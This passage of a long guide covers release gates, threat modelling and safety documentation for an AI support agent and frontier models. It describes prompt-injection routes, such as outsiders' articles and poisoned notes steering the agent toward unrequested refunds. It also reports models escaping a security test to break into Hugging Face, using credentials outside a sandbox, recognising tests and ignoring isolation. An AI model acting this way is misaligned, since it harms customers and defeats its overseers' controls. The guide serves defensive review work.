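| 3, 7, 4, 8 | 0 | A poisoned note causes a refund in a later session | ADR 9 | Save a note after the model reads an outside article, then start a new session and request £15 | The note is still tier 0, and the tool runner holds the refund |
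| 4, 11 | Not applicable (secrecy) | A reply contains another customer's notes | ADR 9 | Load the wrong customer's notes in 20 test conversations | No reply goes out |
| 3, 6 | 0 | An article leads the model to request a refund that nobody asked for | None | 300 trials with 30 hidden instructions | No refund requests |

A reviewer can use the table to go from a threat to who decided what to do about it and whether the defence works, or from a failed test to the part of the design to change. Each test should also link to its log, which should record the date and the exact version of everything the test used.

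The table makes gaps easy to see. The last row has no decision record because the team never wrote down why it lets outsiders contribute articles that the agent reads. Under a rule like Microsoft's, the missing document alone would stop the release, even if all 300 trials were clean. The document matters because somebody has to accept the risk of relying on outsiders' text, and nobody has done so yet.

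The table omits any threat that nobody thought of. To look for omissions, a reviewer can compare the table with the list of 15 routes through the prompt and, for each route, ask for a row or a reason for leaving it out.

### Changes that reopen the gate

A verdict applies only to the system that the team tested. Under Microsoft's 2012 rules, material changes reopened the privacy review, and these included collecting different types of data or "exhibiting new behavior". The phrase works well enough for ordinary software, which rarely behaves differently until somebody edits it. An AI agent can behave differently because its supplier has updated the model or because somebody has added an article to its knowledge base, so the company should list the changes themselves:

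| Change | What the team does before release |
|---|---|
| New model version | Repeats all trials of the model's behaviour |
| New system prompt or tool description | Repeats the same trials |
| New tool | Redraws the diagram, sets the tool's tier, adds rows to the evidence table and tests every route to the tool |
| New data source | Adds its flow and tier, then plants attacks in it |
| New permission for an existing tool | Checks the assumptions in the decision records and repeats the tests of the code |
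| New kind of attack on similar systems | Adds it to the trials and repeats them |

The evidence table keeps this manageable. A new model version affects the last row but not the first two, which test only the tool runner's code.

The entry for new attacks follows an old Microsoft practice. Lipner and Howard's reviewers checked whether a product could withstand vulnerabilities recently reported in similar software. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* likewise turns each failure in live use into a permanent test case. In its announcement of RAMPART, Microsoft suggests adding a new tool or data source and its safety test in the same set of code changes, so that a colleague sees both together.

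Changes at a supplier are harder to catch. The company should fix the model version in its contract or settings if it can. If the supplier offers only a name that always points to the latest version, the team can run a small set of trials every night and reopen the gate when the results shift.

### Exceptions

Sometimes a team has a good reason to release a system that fails a criterion. Microsoft's *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance* points out that raising a standard automatically puts some teams in breach of it, and they need time to catch up. Under this guidance, an exception request must give the reason, any short-term measures that reduce the risk, a plan for meeting the standard and an expiry date. The severity of the risk determines which level of management decides. If the exception expires before the team has fixed the problem, the approval process starts again.

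Suppose the support agent's 300 trials produce two refund requests. The team wants to release it anyway, because customers are waiting days for replies, and asks for a 30-day exception. During that time, the prompt builder will omit outsiders' articles from any prompt where the refund tool is available. Holt, the head of customer support, can approve the exception if the likely losses stay within the £500-a-month limit in ADR 12. Somebody more senior has to approve anything above that.

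Exceptions weaken a gate when they become routine. A 90-day exception that managers renew three times suspends the criterion for about a year, although each renewal may have looked reasonable. Several small exceptions can also add up to a risk that nobody would have accepted as a whole. A company can limit this by requiring someone more senior to sign each renewal, and by showing the signer every exception already open for that system.

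Lowering the bar has the same effect and leaves less trace. Microsoft's guidance is to set the bug bar early and never relax it, but also to update it for new threats. Those two aims conflict only if an update makes the bar more lenient. A team that needs a lower standard can ask for an exception, which at least has a name and an expiry date on it.

To make repeatability measurable, the gate's record should include the verdict both before and after exceptions. Two reviewers may agree that the agent failed its trials but disagree about whether a 30-day grace period is acceptable. If the record included only the final decision, they would appear to disagree about the evidence.

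### Whether gates become box-ticking

Critics argue that fixed criteria encourage teams to do the minimum. A developer who knows that the gate requires a trust-tier table will produce one, even if nobody has thought about the tiers. Microsoft, which did much to popularise such gates, shares some of this concern. Its February 2026 account of secure development for AI calls the process "a way of working, not a checklist". It argues that security policy fails when people tick off requirements mechanically, and that AI systems are too flexible for one rigid list, so teams need guidance they can adapt. Microsoft's RAMPART announcement similarly calls for a continuous discipline instead of a periodic checkpoint.

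Developers shouldn't see the hidden instructions in the test suite, because a team could tune its agent to refuse those 30 and leave it open to a 31st. Lipner and Howard had a similar worry about penetration tests. If the final review turned up many flaws, they wanted the team to go back and find out why the earlier work had missed them, rather than simply fix them and ship.

But guidance that each team adapts to its own situation will produce different verdicts on similar systems, and a team with a deadline will tend to adapt it in favor of release. Fixed minimum criteria are harder to argue with when the pressure to release is greatest. Microsoft still uses them, in its bug bar and in RAMPART's tests, which give a pass or a fail that can stop a build. According to SecurityBrief, Microsoft's revised Responsible AI Standard combines baseline requirements with scenario-specific rules that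 can be changed as risks change.

Microsoft offers no figures on whether teams with fixed criteria release safer systems than teams without them, so the choice rests on argument. A combination of fixed criteria and reviewer judgment seems best, provided the company is clear about how the two interact. The reviewer of the support agent should be free to block the release over a threat that isn't in the criteria, as long as they add it to the evidence table with a test. But if the agent fails its 300 trials, the team needs an exception from Holt to release it, even if the reviewer thinks everything else about it looks good.

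## Release gates at AI developers, in standards and in law

The company can write its own release gate for the support agent, but it buys the model from a supplier that has gates too. Standards bodies and governments also ask for written evidence about AI systems. Four questions help to judge all these arrangements: did somebody write the criterion before the test, who decides, what record do they keep, and could an outsider repeat the review?

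### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", and the same condition applies to a Critical model during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

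In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had written the threshold before it tested the model, and reaching it triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. By then, OpenAI had also decided to replace the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that most of the framework's text dates from December 2023 and that OpenAI thinks the framework no longer fits the systems the company builds.

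OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages, with a safety review before a model moves to the next. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sealed environments. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally OpenAI releases it to the public. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the move to staff use greatly changes the risk, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before that move, OpenAI tests for specific failures, such as getting around security limits, and replays records of past programming work to see how the model behaves. Before public release, it runs more tests and publishes the results in a system card. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

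A single gate before public release would come too late to prevent some harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model mainly responsible was for internal research, and OpenAI had no plans to release it.

The November document is less clear about who decides. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, so a reader can't tell which decisions either body sees. At each stage, the company asks whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, but the document sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient".

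### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic publishes a system card for each major model and, since version 3.0 of the policy, Risk Reports that assess the risk from all its deployed models together. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

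Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives a useful example of a recorded verdict. Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It held this view "with some uncertainty" and kept the previous model's biological safeguards on Fable, the version for general use. A later reviewer can see the threshold, the verdict, how certain Anthropic was and how it responded to the uncertainty.

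Thresholds written in advance can still be ambiguous. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set one at AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity, and about five weeks later Anthropic specified that it meant the first. Until then, two reviewers could have followed the policy and disagreed about whether a model had met the threshold.

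Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines critical capability levels. Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model against them before its first external release, and sets lower alert thresholds for early warning. A model that reaches a critical level can be released only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework doesn't name this body. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique, calls the section on governance thin and objects that the company relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

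### Where judgement remains

Google's test for a release is whether the added likelihood of harm "has been reduced to an acceptable level". Google lists considerations for reviewers to weigh, including how well the safeguards work, how many people will use the model and how often similar harm has occurred, but it doesn't say how much each should count. Two reviewers could agree that a model has reached the critical level for cyber attacks, and that testers got past its safeguards in 2% of attempts, and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

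Google also considers what other companies' public models can do. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google's model adds less risk, so a release that failed could later pass without any change to the model or its tests. A sensible reason for this is that withholding a model does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

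Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Google could make the assessments easier to repeat by recording the evidence for each consideration and how much that consideration affected the verdict. A second reviewer might still disagree, but would know whether the disagreement was about the safeguards or the competitor.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, from evidence through stated steps, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Unlike a list of completed tests, a safety case also has to give the reasons why those tests are enough.

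A short one for the support agent might argue that no outside contributor's text can cause a refund without staff approval:

1. Every refund goes through the tool runner. The evidence is the list of programs with access to the payment account.
2. The tool runner knows the lowest tier of anything in the prompt. The evidence is a test in which a note saved after reading an outside article keeps tier 0.
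3. The tool runner holds any refund that requires a higher tier. The evidence is the 40 test requests, all of which it held.

A reviewer first checks that the evidence is genuine and current, for example by looking up today's access list, and then checks whether it supports the step. One test of a saved note is weak support for step 2, because articles and payment results also have tiers, and the prompt builder could mislabel them. The reviewer then asks whether the three steps together prove the claim, and whether it is the right claim. The claim here would still be true if staff approved every fraudulent refund without reading it, so the company would need another argument about staff approval.

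Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is a much larger argument of this kind. One part has eight numbered claims about misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment across most situations, without Anthropic knowing, is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support it:

| Evidence | Anthropic's conclusion about such misalignment |
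|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with deliberately harmful training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of the models' alignment | Unlikely |

None of the four is enough to support "very unlikely" alone, but together they can be if they would go wrong for different reasons. For example, two tests that each miss a hidden fault half the time will both miss it only a quarter of the time if their errors are independent. If they always miss the same faults, the second test adds nothing. A model that could tell when it was being tested might distort the results of several kinds of test at once, and Anthropic says in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A reviewer who doubts the conclusion can object to a particular step and say what evidence would settle it.

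Two people can still interpret "somewhat unlikely" as different probabilities. Whoever writes a safety case also usually wants to reach its conclusion. A company can counter this by asking a second person to write the strongest case against release from the same evidence.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. It proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that these guidelines cover only that kind of training, not later staff use or public release. OpenAI's November document introduces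 safety cases as a new process. A reviewer deciding on staff use or public release would need different guidelines, since the model's users and permissions change at each of those gates.

### What outsiders can check

Outside testers examine some models before release. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and the evaluator METR tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anyone with similar access could repeat these tests, but to reproduce the developer's release decision they would also need the evidence its managers saw and the rule those managers applied.

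OpenAI has begun to give outsiders more access. In November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the assessment, the four may get access to unreleased models, training data, source code and researchers. Apollo will check four claims: that training did not reward subverting safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it while staff used them, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A sceptic can accept some of these claims and reject others, as with the steps of a safety case.

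OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An outsider could therefore confirm that a model behaves well without learning whether the safety review before release was thorough. Transluce's planned follow-up in early 2027 may help, since it should include information on how test results affect release decisions.

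### What standards ask for in writing

The support agent's company is too small to use most of the AI developers' methods, but it can follow published standards. The US standards agency NIST issued version 1.1 of its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) in February 2022 and a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025. One task in version 1.1 is to track a program's security requirements, risks and design decisions. NIST's examples include recording the response to each risk and the reasons for any approved exception, so that auditors and maintainers can use the records later. A team that keeps architecture decision records with the security fields already does most of this.

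Other SSDF tasks resemble a release gate. They call for an organisation to define criteria for its security checks, and for an automated process or someone who did not work on the design to review whether it meets the requirements. But each organisation chooses its own criteria, so two companies could both follow the SSDF and reach opposite conclusions about the same agent.

NIST SP 800-218A (July 2024) adds recommendations for AI models to version 1.1 of the Secure Software Development Framework. These include covering poisoned training data and stolen model weights in threat modelling, and checking data for signs of tampering before training on it. Most of them matter more to the supplier of a model than to a company that only buys access to one.

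The European standards body ETSI has a baseline security standard for AI, EN 304 223, which replaced a technical specification from April 2025, TS 104 223. It requires ("shall") developers to keep an audit trail for their models, datasets and prompts, and to test the security of every system before release. It recommends ("should") that they use independent testers. A company could therefore conform even if its own engineers did all the testing. The standard does not set a pass mark for the test results.

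In 2025 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, published *SAFE-AI*, a guide for people who assess AI systems. It links known attacks on AI to the security controls in NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue that US federal agencies use. These agencies already have a release gate, because a named official has to accept a system's remaining risk before the system goes into operation. *SAFE-AI* helps assessors gather evidence for that decision.

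### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the documents described here. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, have to prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market. It must give the key design choices "including the rationale and assumptions made", and describe how the software components build on or feed into one another. An architecture decision record could supply much of the material on design choices, and a data-flow diagram could supply much of the description of the components. Providers also have to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so they can't choose the pass mark after seeing the results.

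These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. During 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The duties would probably not apply to the support agent, because refunding late parcels is not one of the Act's high-risk uses.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to document their design choices and the reasons for them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers. A voluntary code of practice goes further. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to set criteria for acceptable risk and to go ahead with a model only if it meets them.

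California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover how the developer reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and, if it redacts anything, keep the unredacted version for five years. The state doesn't set the threshold, but a developer that publishes one and ignores it can face a fine. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet this law and the EU code. In it, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from several kinds of misuse and from loss of control, but says its work on harmful manipulation is still at an early stage.

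New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has similar rules on published frameworks. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have put a release gate in the law itself, by forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

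| Rule | Gate or document | Can an outsider test the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SSDF and SP 800-218A | Records, plus criteria the organisation chooses | Only if the organisation agrees |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Records and testing before release, with no pass mark | Recommended |
| *SAFE-AI* | Evidence for an agency's existing gate | Assessors can, for the agency |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Gate, with thresholds set in advance | An outside body must for some systems, but most providers assess themselves |
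| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document, with a gate in the voluntary code | The Commission can |
| SB 53 | Document, which makes the developer's own gate binding | No audit required |
| RAISE Act | Document | No audit required |
| SB 315 | Document | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 |

An annual audit would not review each release decision as it is made. A developer may release several models in a year, and a newer model may have replaced the one being audited by the time the auditor arrives. The auditor will depend on the records the developer kept when it decided to release the model.

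### Fixed thresholds or judgement

Developers and their critics disagree about how firmly a company should commit itself in advance. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy set capability levels and the safeguards each would need, and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not have them ready. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced much of this in February 2026.

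People who prefer fixed thresholds want commitments they can rely on. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the change broke promises that many people had based important decisions on, and describes flexibility as the new policy's basic principle. One commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying that outsiders should hold the company to the old policy as an explicit commitment.

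Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work, and prefers published goals, risk reports and a move towards external review. He accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic's record gives some support to both sides. In 2024 it reported that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy, and that the extra time had improved the tests. It also said that its tests could not establish a safety margin that the policy required. Those are good reasons to distrust numbers that a developer sets before it knows what it can measure. But Anthropic could report a three-day breach only because the deadline was exact, and nobody could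 have determined whether it was late if the policy had required evaluations "regularly".

OpenAI also misjudged a model before the Hugging Face break-in. Constantin reports that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since replaced this case-by-case decision with a fixed rule that all reinforcement learning on models above a set level of capability must be monitored, which takes about 20% more computing.

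Fixed numerical thresholds have a different weakness, because a model can meet them for the wrong reason. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. A gate that required a rate below 5% would have passed Mythos 5.2 and stopped Mythos 5.1. But the 5.2 models also more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. Someone therefore has to judge how much of the improvement would last outside the test.

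David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning, argues in an essay that AI companies aren't careful enough and that their culture matters more than specific rules or new laws. Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees that people determined to game a rule will manage it, but wants rules and laws as well. Outsiders can also check whether a company missed a deadline much more easily than they can check its culture.

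A developer can apply a safeguard whether or not a model has crossed the threshold. By early 2026, Anthropic found that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, regardless of the threshold. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about whether a model had crossed it and still require the same report.

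That works for a report, which is a small burden compared with delaying a release. For more burdensome safeguards, a developer could publish a fixed threshold and any exceptions it grants, so that a company buying the model could see which rule the developer set aside and why.

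## Checking the documents and finding threats by program

Suppose a developer gives the support agent a new tool that looks up late parcels on the courier's website. The change takes an afternoon, and nobody updates the data-flow diagram or the trust-tier table. Text from the courier's site now enters the prompt by a route that neither document shows. Two reviewers who later work from those documents may agree closely with each other, but both will miss the new route.

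This gap between a system and its documents is known as drift. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, call it "the real enemy" of threat modelling for agents, because developers keep adding tools, editing system prompts and connecting new kinds of memory. A document can also be wrong from the start. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents had been exchanging messages in a test where OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another. Teams therefore have to test the boundaries they draw.

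### Extracting a diagram from the code

One cure for an outdated diagram is to generate a new one from the code. Schneider and Scandariato (2023), in *Automatic Extraction of Security-Rich Dataflow Diagrams for Microservice Applications written in Java*, describe a free tool for this called Code2DFD, the source of the diagrams in the student experiment that found a 41% gain. It works on applications made up of many small services. Without running the code, it searches the text for evidence in three ways:

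1. It reads configuration files, which list the services and often name the other services they connect to.
2. It searches for keywords with a fixed meaning. If one service's code contains `@FeignClient(name = "account-service")`, that service sends requests to the account service, so the tool draws a flow between them.
3. It follows names that developers made up. If a developer creates a password encoder and names it "encoder", the tool searches for that name and finds the line that encodes the password.

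Every item in the finished diagram links to a file and line number, so a reviewer can check it.

Schneider and Scandariato tested the tool on ten applications they had not used to develop it. They compared its output with diagrams that one of them had made by hand. Average precision was 0.93 and average recall was 0.85. The tool found all 70 services but missed 29 of the 181 flows. It did worse on security details, such as whether a connection is encrypted, with a recall of 0.75. An extraction took about four seconds on average.

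A missing flow is worse than an extra one, because the reviewer never asks the questions it would have raised, whereas an extra flow wastes only a few minutes of the reviewer's time. So it is safer to use the extracted diagram to check the team's own diagram than to replace it. Where the two differ, at least one is wrong, and an engineer can find out which.

The support agent's team may not be able to use Code2DFD as it stands. The tool reads only Java applications built with the Spring framework, and none of its labels covers a model, a prompt or an agent's memory. Someone would have to write new search rules, such as one for the command that sends a prompt to the model. Leath and Huang's tool, TITO, looks for calls to models, lists of tools and memory systems, but they report no figures for its accuracy.

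### Rules that a diagram must satisfy

An accurate diagram can still show an unsafe design. *xDECAF* (Arp, Hüller and colleagues, 2026) presents a free program that checks a diagram against written rules. Users label the data and the diagram's elements, and specify how each element changes the labels of data passing through it. The program then carries the labels along every route and reports any route that breaks a rule.

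For the support agent, the team could give outside contributors' articles the label `Tier.open` and the payment service the label `Action.refund`. The rule would be:

```
data
with Tier.open
never flows to
node
with Action.refund
```

The label enters with the article at flow 2 and travels along flows 3, 5, 6 and 8 to the payment service. Nothing in the original diagram removes it, so the program reports a violation. The team then adds the check from the trust-tier table, which sends any refund request from a tier 0 context to a staff member. Staff approval changes the label to `Tier.staff`, and the design passes.

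The label also follows a poisoned note into storage at flow 7 and back into a later prompt at flow 4, a route a reviewer could easily forget. But that route forms a loop, and xDECAF resolves loops by rules of thumb, so a person should check those results.

Two reviewers who give xDECAF the same labelled diagram and rules should get the same verdict. The program takes no more than a minute on the most complex of 26 example diagrams, the largest of which has 923 elements. It can also expose mistakes in the diagrams. When researchers ran it on 132 diagrams of open-source applications, 17 gave unexpected results, and the researchers traced all 17 to faults in versions that people had edited by hand.

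But the program checks only the diagram. If a developer deletes the approval step from the tool runner's code, the design will still pass the program's check. The team also needs the 40 test requests to the tool runner.

### Checks on every change to the code

A program can't easily compare two drawings, so some teams keep the threat model as a text file beside the code. With the free tool pytm, a team describes the elements and flows in Python. With Threagile, also free, it lists them in a structured text file. Each tool draws a diagram and uses built-in rules to list threats. Because the model is text, the project's history shows who changed a flow and when.

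The company could run its checks whenever somebody proposes a change. For the courier tool, they would go like this:

1. The developer submits the code for the new tool.
2. A program extracts the flows from the code and compares them with the text file. The file doesn't mention the courier's website, so the check fails.
3. The developer adds the website, its flow and its tier, which is 0 because outsiders write the text.
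4. The rule checker looks for forbidden routes from the website to a refund.
5. The automated tests send the tool runner refund requests from contexts that include text from the website.
6. A colleague reviews the code, the new flow and the test results together.

TITO does part of this. It can block a change that introduces a threat above a chosen severity, and it can report only new or changed threats. Leath and Huang added the second option because developers stop reading a report that repeats the same warnings every day. A scan of their example agent took about three seconds and found 169 data flows and nine threats.

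Reporting only new threats can miss a harmless-looking change that makes an old weakness worse. For example, outsiders' articles already reach the prompt, and this becomes more dangerous if the agent is allowed to save notes. The company should therefore run a full scan at each release gate, even if it checks only the differences day to day.

Microsoft described a much larger system of this kind in March 2024. Its "compliance engine" collects data from development tools, including CodeQL, which searches code for security flaws. When the engine determines that a product meets a requirement, it keeps the data behind that decision so people can inspect it later. In the older Final Security Review, an adviser confirmed the tools' results once before each release. Microsoft now measures security throughout development because it updates some services several times a day.

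In pilot deployments of CodeQL, teams resolved 92% of the resulting tasks in what Microsoft considered good time. This shows that teams acted on the findings, but it doesn't measure how much safer the products became. In 2023 Microsoft introduced six requirements, retired six and made major updates to 19, so stored evidence is only useful if it includes the version of the requirement that the product met. Microsoft also accepts that it may never fully automate some controls.

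### Finding code that breaks a recorded decision

Architecture decision records are written in ordinary prose, which a language model can read but a rule checker can't. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* tested language models on 980 records from 109 open-source projects, which yielded 1,317 accepted decisions. For each decision, a program retrieved the five pieces of code closest to it in meaning. The model Marco-o1 then classified the code as following the decision, breaking it or not providing enough evidence to tell. Three other models checked its answers.

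People marked a sample of 305 decisions by hand. Marco-o1 was right on 91%, Qwen3 on 90%, Mistral Nemo on 85% and Llama 3.1 on 83%. Marco-o1 caught 88% of the violations, and 93% of the violations it reported were real. All four are small models with freely available weights, and today's best models may well be more accurate.

The models had most trouble with decisions that code alone can't settle. Marco-o1 recognised only 69% of these and gave a verdict on the rest anyway. In 92 of the 305 cases at least one model was wrong, and the researchers sorted these cases by the kind of decision:

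| Kind of decision | Misjudged cases | Possible example for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and deployment | 39 | Only the tool runner's account can reach the payment service |
| General principle or intention | 24 | Treat text from outsiders as hostile |
| Interaction between parts | 16 | A saved note keeps the tier of its context |
| Several conditions at once | 9 | Hold a refund if it takes the order's total above £20 and the context is below tier 2 |
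| Unstated or run-time context | 4 | Losses stay below £500 a month |

The researchers classified only the cases that a model got wrong, so these counts are not error rates. The first row still matters, since ADR 12 depends on who has access to the payment account. Part of the problem may be simple to fix, because the researchers gave the models only source code, and deployment settings are often in other files.

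The accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high, because the people who marked the sample could see the models' answers and reasons, which may have swayed them. The four models' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.72, but the three checking models had also seen Marco-o1's answer. In a blind double review, the reviewers would not have seen earlier answers.

This method can also raise false alarms. Marco-o1's instructions were to treat a decision as broken if the retrieved code showed no trace of it. If the search missed the function that enforces the £20 limit, the model could report a violation that doesn't exist. A team should use such a report to decide where to look, then run the test named in the record, because checking that a refund of £20.01 is held gives better evidence than a model's reading of the code.

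### Decision records drafted by a model

Models can write decision records too. *GADR* describes a program that drafts them from meeting transcripts. The researchers ran it three times on each of five meetings. Its drafts covered about 18 of the 23 decisions that senior architects identified, and the set of records varied less between runs than when a model was given a single plain request. With the plain request, the model sometimes merged unrelated decisions or turned a passing comment into a record.

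The program also inserted details that nobody had mentioned. In a draft about an online game, it wrote that the network should support 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users. Those numbers came from another project's record, which the program had retrieved as background. Students who had taken part in the meetings judged the drafts clear and complete in 51 of 55 assessments, so a well-written record may still be inaccurate.

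Mistakes in decision records now matter more because AI coding agents use the records as instructions. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports on a discussion among 22 software practitioners and researchers, in which participants described decision records as a lasting memory for agents that otherwise forget everything between sessions. If people at a meeting discuss raising a refund limit to £50 but don't agree to it, and the draft record marks the idea as accepted, a coding agent could raise the limit anyway.

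A named person should therefore check each draft's status and every figure in it against the transcript before accepting the draft. The files also need their own tier, because anyone who can edit a record can influence the agent that writes the tool runner's code.

### Language models that list threats

Programs can also look for threats. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool does this by applying fixed rules to a diagram. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) compared Microsoft's tool with their own, ThreMoLIA, which used the language model GPT-5. They used two applications deliberately built with security flaws. AzureGoat has 7 known weaknesses, and VulnBank, an imitation bank with an AI customer-support feature, has 63.

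Both tools received diagrams and descriptions of the applications, without the lists of weaknesses. The researchers changed the applications' names, in case GPT-5 had learned about their flaws in training. An expert then counted a weakness as covered if at least one threat on a tool's list described it or the condition that made it possible:

| Tool and input | AzureGoat, of 7 | VulnBank, of 63 |
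|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 4 | 35 |
| ThreMoLIA, no extra documentation | 7 | 46 |
| ThreMoLIA, some extra documentation | Not tested | 54 |
| ThreMoLIA, more documentation | Not tested | 52 |
| ThreMoLIA, last two results merged | Not tested | 58 |

ThreMoLIA's best configuration covered 65 of the 70 weaknesses, while Microsoft's tool covered 39. Microsoft's tool missed all ten weaknesses in VulnBank's AI customer support, although it found all the bank's weaknesses in session management and in code that runs in the user's browser.

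The gap of 26 overstates ThreMoLIA's advantage, because its best result merged runs and used documentation that Microsoft's tool did not have. Without that documentation, ThreMoLIA covered 53 weaknesses, which is still a clear lead. More seriously, the researchers did not count false alarms, so a tool that listed every imaginable threat would have scored 70 out of 70. Somebody still has to read each threat and decide whether it is valid, even though Adamov and colleagues are right that a threat can be valid when the application has no matching flaw.

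The merged result is also a rare test of the method of estimating missed threats from the overlap between two lists. The two ThreMoLIA settings covered 54 and 52 weaknesses, and 58 between them, so they had 48 in common. The estimated total is 54 × 52 / 48, or about 58.5, which suggests that the two lists together missed almost nothing, but they missed five of the 63. Both lists came from the same model and were likely to miss the same weaknesses, so their agreement was poor evidence of completeness.

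### How the models compare with experts

Tools that find threats can be tested against known flaws in training applications or against experts' lists. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2025) compares 56 threat models from six tools that use language models with four baselines drawn from the work of novices and experts. The tools analysed two systems with biometric authentication, such as fingerprint or face recognition.

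The tools' threats somewhat resembled those that people had listed, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially on the threats that experts had found. A program matched the lists by similarity of meaning, so some pairs may be wrong. The way a tool prompted its model mattered about as much as the model's reasoning ability, so a company that buys a better model but writes a careless prompt could lose much of the benefit.

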